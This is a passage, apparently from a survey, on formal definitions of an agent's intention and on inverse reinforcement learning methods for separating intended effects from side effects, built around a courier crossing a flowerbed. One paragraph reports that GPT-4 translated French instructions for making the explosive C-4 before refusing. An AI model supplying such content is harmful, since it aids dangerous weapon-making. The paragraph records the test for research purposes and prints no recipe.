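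Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to this part of the definition. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets more utility the longer its user watches, so it shows addictive ones. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible outcome for the program, but it cannot influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep but does not intend the user to stay awake and watch, although that was its reason for choosing addictive videos.

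Their own definition keeps the idea of a guarantee but applies it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose an agent follows a policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat{\pi}$. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes $Y$ in the circumstances $W$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed, in } W, \text{ as } \pi \text{ would leave it}\big]$$

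and neither $Y$ nor $W$ could be any smaller. Circumstances in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did make no difference to the comparison, so they drop out, and the sleeping user drops out with them. Ward and colleagues prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, the agent's decision is always a cause of any outcome it intends.

The phrase "in the agent's own model" also allows for mistaken beliefs, such as those of the courier who takes a snow-covered garden bed for lawn. A learner that uses its own map of the garden is testing intention against its own beliefs instead of the courier's. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) restate the 2018 definition in a model that all the participants share. They suggest that this version may suit an arbiter or system designer judging someone's intentions from outside.

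### The test applied to the courier

In the original garden, crossing takes 4 minutes and the path takes 7. Unlike the path, crossing shortens the walk and tramples the bed. We can give the path either effect, or both, and see which changes make it as good as crossing.

| What the path would also bring | Score with $w = -1$ | Score with $w = +1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $-7$ | $-7$ |
| A 4-minute walk | $-4$ | $-4$ |
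| A trampled bed | $-8$ | $-6$ |
| Both | $-5$ | $-3$ |
| *Score for crossing* | $-5$ | $-3$ |

With $w = -1$, a 4-minute path is already better than crossing, so the time saved is the whole reason for crossing and trampling is a side effect. The two options are also equally good when the path brings both effects, but that doesn't make trampling part of the reason, because shortening the walk is enough by itself to remove the preference for crossing.

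With $w = +1$, a 4-minute path is still worth 1 unit less than the courier's chosen path. It equals the chosen path only if taking it also tramples the flower bed, so the courier intends both to save time and to trample the flowers.

That second answer is questionable. Saving three minutes would have been reason enough to cross, since a courier who cared nothing about flowers would also have crossed. Most people would probably say that this man crossed to save time and happened to enjoy the damage, in which case the trampling is a welcome side effect.

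But the courier's situation has the same structure as Louis's. If both routes had taken 7 minutes, he would still have crossed for the pleasure of trampling, at $-6$ against $-7$. Either reason would have been enough on its own, just as either death would have been enough for Louis. A definition that excuses the courier because he would have crossed just to save time must also excuse Louis for killing Rufus, because Louis would have gone ahead just to kill Sibella. The two men differ in how they planned. Louis presumably thought about where both victims would be sitting, while the courier gave no thought to how to step on more flowers. Bratman's account of intention uses such facts about planning, but the test uses only the scores.

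In this garden, the test amounts to finding the sign of $w$, which is the more useful result for a learner. Trampling is a side effect for any weight between $-3$ and 0, and intended for any weight above 0. This holds only if nothing else about crossing matters to the courier. Suppose crossing also muddies his boots, which he dislikes enough to lower its score by 1.5. With $w = +1$, crossing now scores $-4.5$, so a 4-minute path beats it and trampling no longer counts as intended. He likes trampling flowers as much as before, but that liking alone is too weak to outweigh the mud.

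The test also treats acting *because* an effect will occur as acting *in order to* produce it, which Kamm keeps apart. For the courier who would not have accepted a job without the exercise, going scored 1 and staying at home scored 0, but staying would score 3 if he could get the same exercise there. Under the test, he therefore intends to get the exercise, even if he only set out to deliver a parcel. Kamm's host would likewise intend her friends to feel indebted to her.

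To score the bottom half of the table, where the courier takes the path but the bed ends up trampled anyway, we must also decide whether he likes seeing a trampled bed or likes trampling it himself. If he only enjoys doing it himself, a bed that somebody else has flattened is worth nothing to him, and taking the path never scores as high as crossing the bed. Ashton raises a similar problem about the man who blows up his plane, since the 2018 definition depends on how much he would value an insurance payout for a plane that had not exploded. Recorded choices provide no direct evidence of how someone values combinations that never occur.

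### Side effects the agent was sure of

All of these definitions treat the passengers' deaths on the insured plane as unintended. In Ashton's version of the example, the owner can bomb the plane or go shopping. The payout is worth 100 to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value $k$, so bombing scores $100 + k$. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would go shopping and score 101, so the payout fully explains his choice to bomb the plane.

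English law can still count this as murder, through oblique intention, and Ashton adds a matching clause to the formal definitions. Someone who intends one result obliquely intends a separate side effect if its probability is above a chosen threshold. It is enough for the probability to pass the threshold in either of two calculations:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action;
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the success of the intended result.

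The second calculation deals with unreliable bombs. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the first calculation gives the passengers only a 1.5% chance of dying. But they are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

The clause contains no utilities, so the courier who knows he will trample the flowers obliquely intends to do so whether $w$ is $-2$ or 0. The clause also covers trivial side effects. Ashton notes, for example, that the plane's owner obliquely intends not to go shopping.

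### Testing intentions through behaviour

A learner that only observes the courier crossing cannot fill in the table, because his crossings are consistent with both $w = -1$, where trampling is a side effect, and $w = +1$, where it is intended.

Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that does not use utilities. An agent intended a set of outcomes if its behaviour would change once those outcomes were guaranteed whatever it did, and would not change if only some of them were guaranteed. To test the courier, somebody could open a gate that shortens the path to 4 minutes. With $w = -1$ he switches to the path, because time was his only reason for crossing. With $w = +1$ he keeps crossing, so he must have had a further reason.

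They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on utilities under two conditions.

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible intervention.
2. The agent departs from the alternative policy only when doing so brings strictly more utility.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the agent's policy would have produced can change how good an alternative policy is, but not how good the agent's own policy is. If the agent does not intend the outcomes, the alternative is still worse after they are fixed, so an optimal agent has no reason to switch. If the agent does intend them, the alternative becomes at least as good. An optimal agent switches if the alternative is better, and the second condition makes it switch if the two are equally good.

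The courier with $w = +1$ faces a tie when somebody shortens the path and also arranges for the bed to be trampled, because both routes then score $-3$. If he keeps to his usual route in a tie, he goes on crossing after every intervention. On the behavioural definition, he then had no intention, not even to save time.

The first condition excludes people who choose noisily. Under the noisily rational choice model with $\beta = 1$, the courier with $w = -1$ crosses on about 88% of mornings. If the bed will be trampled anyway, he crosses on about 95%. Because his behaviour changes, the definition, read literally, implies that he intends to trample flowers he dislikes trampling. One repair would be to count only changes towards the alternative. A 4-minute path passes this stricter test, since it cuts his crossings to about 27%. The courier with $w = +1$ crosses on about 98% of mornings, and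 on about 95% if the bed will be trampled anyway. Making the trampling inevitable therefore raises one courier's crossing rate and lowers the other's, which reveals the sign of $w$.

A log of trips does not contain such responses, because it records only what the courier does in one garden. The test requires knowing what he would do after somebody changed the garden in a particular way, and in principle it requires this for many different changes. An action with ten effects has 1,023 sets of effects that someone could fix, although most of them would never matter. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every set is not feasible.

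Intention can be defined so that a log is enough to identify it, but only by giving up the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects. Ashton's legal definitions let a court infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent had another option that was less likely to cause it. This is meant to reflect how courts reason when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Taking the path was always less likely to damage the flowers than crossing the bed, so under these definitions all three couriers would directly intend to trample them.

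### Two early trials on machines

Changing the circumstances and watching the response is easier with software than with people. Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of a program trained on those levels, the program ignored it and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was right in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

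They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replied that he should call for emergency help and not treat himself. When he also wrote that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical help. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user had already said "banana", but not when the user had said "apple".

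Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it no longer translated the text once he was certain to have the knowledge. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user mentioned C-4, so the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the mention of C-4 changed its aims by altering how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

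An intervention can mislead a learner about people in the same way. Suppose the courier reads a notice on the gate that the gardener will dig up the flowerbed at noon. The flowers will now be lost whatever he does. But if he had mistaken the snow-covered bed for lawn, he also learns from the notice that there are flowers under the snow. He may then take the path because he would rather not trample them himself. A learner that attributed this change to the certain loss of the flowers would wrongly conclude that he had been crossing the bed in order to destroy them.

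## Getting observations in which the effects come apart

After ten crossings in the original garden, a learner unsure whether the courier disliked trampling ($w = -1$) or liked it ($w = +1$) put the probability of dislike at 0.25. It learned little from those crossings because a courier with either weight has a good reason to cross. To find out how the courier feels about trampling, the learner needs to observe mornings when the courier can avoid the flower bed without losing time.

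### Making both routes take four minutes

Suppose somebody opens a gate that shortens the path from 7 minutes to 4. Crossing now scores $-4 + w$ and the path scores $-4$, so only the flowers distinguish them. Under the noisily rational choice model with $\beta = 1$,

$$P(\text{path} \mid w = -1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.731, \qquad P(\text{path} \mid w = +1) = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.269.$$

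If the courier takes the path, the probability of dislike rises from 0.25 to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.731}{0.25 \times 0.731 + 0.75 \times 0.269} \approx 0.48,$$

and if he takes it again the next morning, it reaches 0.71. Two choices have outweighed the previous ten. One choice of the path here counts for as much as about nine crossings in the original garden.

The learner may need more than two mornings. A courier with $w = -1$ takes the path on both mornings only about 53% of the time. If he takes it once and crosses once, the two choices cancel out and the probability returns to 0.25.

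Equal times also protect the learner from the wrong assumption about noise that misled it in the original garden. With equal times, a courier with $w = -1$ is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose the path as one with $w = +1$. If the learner assumes the wrong $\beta$, it will misjudge how strong this evidence is, but for any positive $\beta$ the choice is still evidence of dislike.

### Waiting for natural variation

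The easiest way to get such mornings is to wait for them. Suppose the gardener leaves the gate open one morning in fifty. A consistent courier with $w = -1$ and $\beta = 5$ will almost certainly take the path on that morning and cross on the other 49.

A learner that began at 0.50 and assumes $\beta = 1$ ends at about 0.013, since the 49 crossings outweigh the one informative choice. A learner that gives equal probability to $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$ ends at about 0.89. So waiting can work, but only if the learner doesn't treat every repetition as new evidence.

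Whatever determines when the gate is open may also affect the courier's choice. Suppose he doesn't care about flowers ($w = 0$) but loses 2 units if the gardener sees him on the bed, and the gate is open only when the gardener is working beside it. On those mornings crossing scores $-6$ and the path scores $-4$, the same as for an unobserved courier with $w = -2$. If the log doesn't record where the gardener was, the learner will attribute the courier's choices to concern about the flowers rather than embarrassment.

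Medical records raise the same difficulty, and there the researcher often cannot run an experiment instead. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, developed a form of IRL for fixed records. In their main example a doctor decides whether to treat a cancer patient, and the treatment affects both tumour volume $U$ and side effects $Z$. From the patient's history $h$, the method predicts both outcomes under each possible action $a$, and it defines the reward as a weighted sum of the predictions:

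$$R(h, a) = w_u\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, h] + w_z\, \mathbb{E}[Z \mid a, h].$$

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants small tumours and few side effects. If $w_u$ is larger in size than $w_z$, the doctor treats aggressively, accepting more side effects to shrink the tumour. Bica and colleagues claim only that doctors' choices can be described this way, not that doctors calculate these predictions.

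The predictions depend on three assumptions:

- Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the chosen treatment would produce.
- Positivity means that every treatment has some chance of being chosen at each step. A courier who always crosses breaks this condition, because his log has no trips by the path from which to predict what the path would bring.
- No hidden confounding means that the record includes everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

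The last of these could fail if, for example, a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look robust, and nobody records how patients look. Robust patients tolerate the drug well, so it seems gentle in the data. When the doctor withholds it from a frail patient, the learner infers that she passed up shrinking the tumour to avoid trivial side effects, and so overestimates how much she minds them.

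"Counterfactual" has a narrower meaning here than in the tests of intention. The method estimates what would have happened to the patient under another treatment, not what the doctor would have chosen if the treatment had had no side effects. To predict that choice, the learner has to rely on the weights it inferred, which don't help if the two outcomes always varied together.

### Pooling several people

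One courier may never face a choice that shows whether he likes trampling, but his colleagues might. If couriers always take the better option, the crossing in the original garden shows only that $w \ge -3$. Suppose a colleague at another house takes a 5-minute path instead of a 4-minute crossing, which shows that $w \le -1$. If the two men share a weight, it lies between $-3$ and $-1$, so both dislike trampling. Otherwise, the man who crossed may still be a vandal with a positive weight on trampling.

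Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when pooling determines a shared reward. They start from the result of Cao and colleagues that one demonstrator's behaviour leaves a free number $v(s)$ for every state. Two demonstrators with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ have two sets of free numbers, but both sets have to give the same reward for every action in every state:

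$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}_1(s' \mid s, a)\, v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}_2(s' \mid s, a)\, v_2(s').$$

With 100 street corners and 4 turns at each, this gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 199. This is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

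Rolland and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid of 100 squares with 4 moves. In one version a move sent the agent to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time, and in the other 20% of the time. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. It also held when the two agents moved in identical grids but discounted later rewards differently. With real data, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for a known margin of error.

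Adding more demonstrators can't identify the whole reward if part of the state changes by itself, as the weather does. We could add 5 units to the reward for every rainy morning without changing what any courier does in any garden, because nothing a courier does affects whether it rains.

Failing to identify the reward may not matter. In a grid with gusts of wind, observing four demonstrators who faced different winds wasn't enough to identify the reward, but every reward that fitted all four produced optimal behaviour under new patterns of wind. A learner would need to know how people feel about the wind itself only if the learner could change the wind.

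Assuming that the reward depends only on a short list of known features also removes a lot of ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Data from two demonstrators did not determine the reward when its form was unrestricted. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same kind of data determined all three weights exactly.

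#### People who look different distances ahead

Differences in foresight can separate effects that arrive at different times. In the garden where the only way in crosses the flower bed, the dutiful courier values a delivery at 10 and trampling at $-4$, while the vandal values them at 2 and $+4$. Both scored the 4-minute trip at 2. If the delivery counts at once but the flowers die the next day, and each man multiplies next-day effects by $\gamma$, the trip scores $d - 4 + \gamma w$, where $d$ is the value of the delivery and $w$ is the value of trampling.

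| How far he looks ahead | Dutiful courier | Vandal |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | $10 - 4 - 4 = 2$ | $2 - 4 + 4 = 2$ |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | $10 - 4 - 2 = 4$ | $2 - 4 + 2 = 0$ |

With $\beta = 1$, a short-sighted dutiful courier sets out on about 98% of mornings and a short-sighted vandal on 50%. If a far-sighted and a short-sighted courier have the same rewards, the learner can solve two equations for $d$ and $w$.

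But the learner has to know which discount factor belongs to which man. If both men are dutiful and the learner swaps their discount factors, it solves $d + 0.5w = 6$ and $d + w = 8$, gets 4 for both $d$ and $w$, and wrongly concludes that both men like dead flowers.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the demonstrators' discount factors are unknown. In their toy domain, demonstrators weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid was compatible with some reward function that reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour exactly. About 40% of those reward functions transferred badly to new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on the researchers' measure. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors fitted, and the same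 was true in two other small domains.

These figures assume that the learner knows each policy exactly. Yao and colleagues note that in practice their algorithm only matches behaviour to within a tolerance, so more discount factors fit. People may not even have a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so that a short delay matters much more when it is close than when it is far off. Such a person might sincerely plan to spare the flowers next week and then trample them when the day comes.

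### Choosing the environment

A learner that can choose the gardens doesn't need to wait or assume that different people want the same things, and it can also measure how much the courier minds. Suppose his true weight $w$ is $-2$, but the learner knows only that it lies between $-3$ and 3. He always takes the better option, and crossing always takes 4 minutes.

| Length of path | What he does | What the learner then knows |
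|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Takes the path | $-3 \le w \le 0$ |
| 5.5 minutes | Takes the path | $-3 \le w \le -1.5$ |
| 6.25 minutes | Crosses the bed | $-2.25 \le w \le -1.5$ |

Each garden halves the range, so after seven the learner knows the weight to within 0.05.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh extended this to a reward with a separate number for each of $d$ states. Their experimenter can make any action lead to any state with any probability. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between those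 of the worst and best states. All the states can be tested at the same time, so the number of experiments needed for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. The experiments leave only the reward's scale and any added constant undetermined.

Nobody can rearrange a real street so freely, and Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square $x$ and passes through a square $y$ on the way. It may use $y$ only to reach $x$, much as the courier may use the flowerbed only as a short cut, or it may also like being at $y$. Rearranging the walls showed that the agent valued $y$. Another arrangement showed that it preferred $y$ to $x$ when $x$ was at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4.

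Amin and Singh then tested several ways of choosing walls in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their greedy method picked the maze expected to rule out the most candidate rewards even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5, which is too large to reliably tell the square worth 10 from the others.

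These figures come from a learner that saw what the agent would do from every square. A later paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. According to the paper, earlier work on cooperative IRL, where a person acts partly to inform the machine, had considered only a single environment, which leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

#### Looking for the garden where the robot would do worst

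Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste effort on reward differences that never affect what a robot should do. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) instead chooses environments by expected loss. For each candidate environment, the learner finds the behaviour with the lowest expected loss under its current beliefs about the reward. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected loss is greatest.

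Here is the calculation for the learner that puts the probability of $w = -1$ at 0.25 and of $w = +1$ at 0.75.

| Length of path | Expected loss if the robot crosses | Expected loss if it takes the path |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | $0$ | $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3.5$ |
| 4 minutes | $0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ | $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$ |
| 3.5 minutes | $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$ | $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ |

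In the original garden, the robot loses nothing by crossing, whichever weight is right, so there is no point in watching the courier there again. The best garden for the next demonstration has a path that takes 3.5 minutes. The learner's current estimate is that the courier probably likes trampling, and his choice in this garden would show whether he likes it enough to give up half a minute.

In a simulated maze with three goals and patches of lava, Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner move obstacles between rounds. Two demonstrations in each of three designed mazes revealed all the goals and most or all of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in random mazes also failed to reveal some goals, and some of those mazes were impossible to solve.

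The advantage was less consistent on harder tasks, where the learner chose from 20 ready-made variations. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards and scored them in unseen variations, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert's behaviour scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Randomly chosen environments | Designed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
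| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

The last three tasks involve controlling simulated bodies under altered physics. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, variety helped, but the differences between random and designed choices are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, programs that copied the expert without learning any reward scored over 100, better than all the methods in the table.

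Designing environments also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to work out grows with the square of the number of rounds. With a courier, the gates and the demands on his patience would probably be a bigger problem than the computation.

### Asking about hypothetical cases

Asking the courier, "If the path also took 4 minutes, which way would you go?" is much easier. If he truthfully says he would take the path, then $-4 + w \le -4$, so $w \le 0$. Each answer narrows the feasible set to rewards that fit both his answers and his behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli treat such comparisons between trajectories as a source of information about a reward, alongside demonstrations.

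Questions can also cover cases that the tests of intention require but that no gate could create. We could ask whether he would still visit the house if the parcel were going to arrive without him, or whether he would mind if somebody else had trampled the bed.

The weakness is that he can say he would take the path without having to take it. Suppose a courier with $w = -1$ would say "the path" 90% of the time, and one with $w = +1$ would say it 70% of the time to seem considerate. That answer raises the probability of dislike only from 0.25 to 0.30, whereas taking the path raised it to 0.48. If he says he would cross, the probability falls to 0.10, since few people would make up an unflattering answer. He may also answer honestly but be wrong about what he would do, especially if he has never thought about the flowers.

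### Effects that cannot be separated, and tests that change the answer

Some pairs of effects occur together however anyone changes the garden. Walking on a flower always presses on it, and killing it always leaves it dead. If two features have the same value for every action in every state, observing more gardens and more couriers will still reveal only the sum of their weights. This is why Rolland and colleagues' theorem about known features requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

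For a robot with the courier's options, only the sum matters. How the sum divides between the two effects starts to matter when the robot can do something he couldn't. For example, a delivery drone can fly over the bed without touching it, but its draught may strip the petals. The robot would then need to know whether the courier minded the pressure of boots or the loss of the blooms. His walks couldn't have shown this, but asking him a hypothetical question might.

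Another problem arises when the test changes how people behave. The results on chosen environments assume that the demonstrator has the same reward in each. That is reasonable for a simulated agent in a maze, but a courier may notice the new gate and someone taking notes beside it. Suppose being seen on the bed lowers his reward by 2 units. At equal times, a courier with $w = -1$ now takes the path on about 95% of mornings, and one with $w = +1$ takes it on about 73%. Two choices of the path should therefore raise the probability of dislike from 0.25 to only about 0.36, but a learner that ignores the effect of being watched will raise it to 0.71.

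He might also take the path because he knows a robot will copy him and thinks robots should keep off flowerbeds. That could be a good lesson for the robot, but it is poor evidence of what he wants when he delivers parcels by himself. Leaving the gate open without explanation would reduce both effects, though in many settings it would be wrong to experiment on people without telling them.

Other tests would do harm. Opening a gate is safe to try because it gives the courier less reason to trample anything. Testing whether he stops crossing when the damage is guaranteed means trampling a bed on every trial. The difference is much greater with Bennett's bombers. An air force could offer a pilot a way to destroy the factory without killing anyone and see whether he takes it. But it would have to arrange the civilians' deaths to find out whether he would stay on the ground if they were going to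 die anyway.

Using a simulator avoids the harm, but it may also remove what the person cared about. A pilot who knows that the people on his screen aren't real has no deaths to weigh against destroying the factory, so his choices may reveal little about how much he would mind killing real people.

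## Learning from corrections that change more than was meant

A person who sees a robot doing something wrong can push it. The learner can then compare the motion the robot had planned with the corrected one, a comparison that a log of finished trips doesn't allow. But pushes are imprecise. Someone who presses down on a robot arm to bring a cup nearer the table may also tip the cup, and the robot's sensors register both changes.

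### Giving credit for every change

Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the push lasts and then goes back to its planned movement. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reasoned that people often push a robot because it has the wrong reward weights. Their robot plans the best trajectory $\xi_r$ under its current weights. When somebody pushes the arm, it bends the plan in the direction of the push and takes the result, $\xi_h$, to be what the person wanted. It then adjusts the weight of every feature:

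$$\theta_k^{\text{new}} = \theta_k^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[f_k(\xi_h) - f_k(\xi_r)\big].$$

Here $f_k(\xi)$ is the total of feature $k$ along a trajectory, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far one push moves the weights. If a feature's total rises, its weight rises too, whether or not the person was thinking about that feature. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning.

Suppose the robot starts with weights of zero on closeness to the table and on tilt. A push raises the total for closeness by 0.6 and the total for tilt by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1, so the learned reward now favors tilting the cup as well as keeping it low. The person has to push again to remove the weight on tilt. If the second push straightens the cup ($-0.2$) but also lifts it slightly ($-0.1$), the weights become 0.25 and 0, which reverses part of the intended change in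 closeness.

The rule comes from the noisily rational choice model. A corrected trajectory is more probable the more reward it brings and the closer it stays to the robot's plan. Computing that probability exactly requires considering every trajectory the person could have pushed the robot onto, which takes too long while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore use an approximation that compares the corrected trajectory only with the planned one.

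The researchers had ten people push a robot arm carrying a cup, to test whether learning from pushes helps at all. The participants had to keep the cup upright, bring it lower, or steer it away from a laptop. The researchers chose and demonstrated the correct behaviour, so they knew what the robot ought to learn. Participants spent less time and force correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it went back to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 on average when it learned and 1.7 when it did not. But each task had only one feature besides the length of the movement, so the study could not show how much a robot learns from changes nobody meant to make.

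### Changing one weight at a time

Unintended changes are hard to avoid. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) notes that people struggle to coordinate all the joints of a robot arm well enough to show it an exact motion. Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change a single feature.

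Ideally, the robot would pick the feature by computing how changing each weight would alter its best trajectory, then finding which alteration the push most resembled. This is also too slow, so the method uses the approximation that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then picks the feature whose total changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, closeness changed by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2, so the weight on closeness rises to 0.3 and the weight on tilt stays at zero.

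The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. A push meant to straighten the cup by 0.2 might also lower it by 0.3, and the robot would learn only about height. The rule also loses information when a person means to change two things with one push. If they lower the cup by 0.6 and straighten it by 0.4, the robot ignores the straightening, and they have to push again.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body by mistake. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot on an average of 5.24 timesteps, and the one-at-a-time robot on 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the rules gave the same result.

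Then they recruited twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both rules. The researchers compared the learned weights with the correct ones, counted updates in the wrong direction, measured time and force, and had participants fill out a questionnaire.

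| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle under the learned weights | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup height under the learned weights | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
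| Time and force people spent | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The rule that assumes a single intended change did best when two things needed changing. The assumption covers only one moment, so a participant could fix the height and then the angle. The researchers had also told participants how each robot would interpret their pushes, which may have encouraged them to do this. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the angle, but the robot learned less about the height, possibly because some downward pushes tipped the cup more than they lowered it and so taught the robot nothing about height.

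Participants also thought the one-at-a-time robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing. But they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and the two robots' movements during the tasks were about equally good overall.

### Unnoticed effects and accepted ones

Losey and colleagues describe these extra changes as accidental. A person who lowers the cup without noticing that it tips has not accepted the tilt for the sake of a lower cup, so the doctrine of double effect doesn't apply. Even Sidgwick's wide definition of intention, which includes foreseen side effects, doesn't cover a tilt the person didn't foresee. The tilt is therefore no evidence of how the person feels about it, and a learner is right to ignore it.

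An accepted effect is different, as a delivery robot in the original garden shows. The robot loses 1 unit per minute and gives trampling a weight of zero, so it sets off across the flowerbed. The bed's owner, who values time at the same rate, pushes it onto the path. She knows the path takes longer and thinks her flowers are worth the delay. Compared with the robot's plan, the path adds 3 minutes and reduces the number of trampled beds by 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot learns the following.

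| Learning rule | Weight per minute | Weight per trampled bed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | $-1$ | $0$ |
| All-at-once | $+0.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| One-at-a-time, time in minutes | $+0.5$ | $0$ |
| One-at-a-time, time in tens of minutes | $-1$ | $-0.5$ |
| *What the push supports* | $-1$ | $-3$ or lower |

The all-at-once robot concludes that the owner likes slow deliveries, so at a house with no flowers it would take the longest route it could find. The one-at-a-time robot makes the same mistake if it measures time in minutes, because the change of 3 in time is bigger than the change of 1 in flowers. If it measures time in tens of minutes, the change in time is only 0.3, so it learns about the flowers instead. Losey and colleagues scale their features to make such comparisons fair, but somebody still has to choose the scale. Even with time in tens of minutes, the owner has to push the robot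 seven times before it goes round the flowers by itself.

One part of their approach therefore carries over to foreseen effects. A correction can raise a feature without the person wanting it to, and a rule that updates only the intended feature will not teach the robot to value a side effect that the person merely accepted. If the robot already had the right weight for the side effect, as it did for the cup's angle when only the height was wrong, leaving that weight unchanged is also correct.

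The reason for ignoring slips does not apply to the delay. By accepting three extra minutes, the owner shows that she minds the delay less than losing the flowers, and a robot that dismisses the delay as a slip ignores one of the two things she compared. The delay also won't cancel out over many pushes, as random slips tend to, because it comes with every successful push.

The evidence an accepted effect provides also depends on which other pushes were possible. Suppose there are only two ways to lower the cup by 0.6, and one tips it by 0.2 while the other tips it by 0.6. Someone who chooses the first has avoided the worse tilt. If we ignore effort, a noisily rational person with zero weights would be equally likely to make either push or leave the arm alone, for an average tilt of about 0.27. The observed tilt of 0.2 is lower, so a learner that considered all three options would lower its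 weight on tilt. The all-at-once rule raises that weight because it compares 0.2 only with the level cup in the robot's plan.

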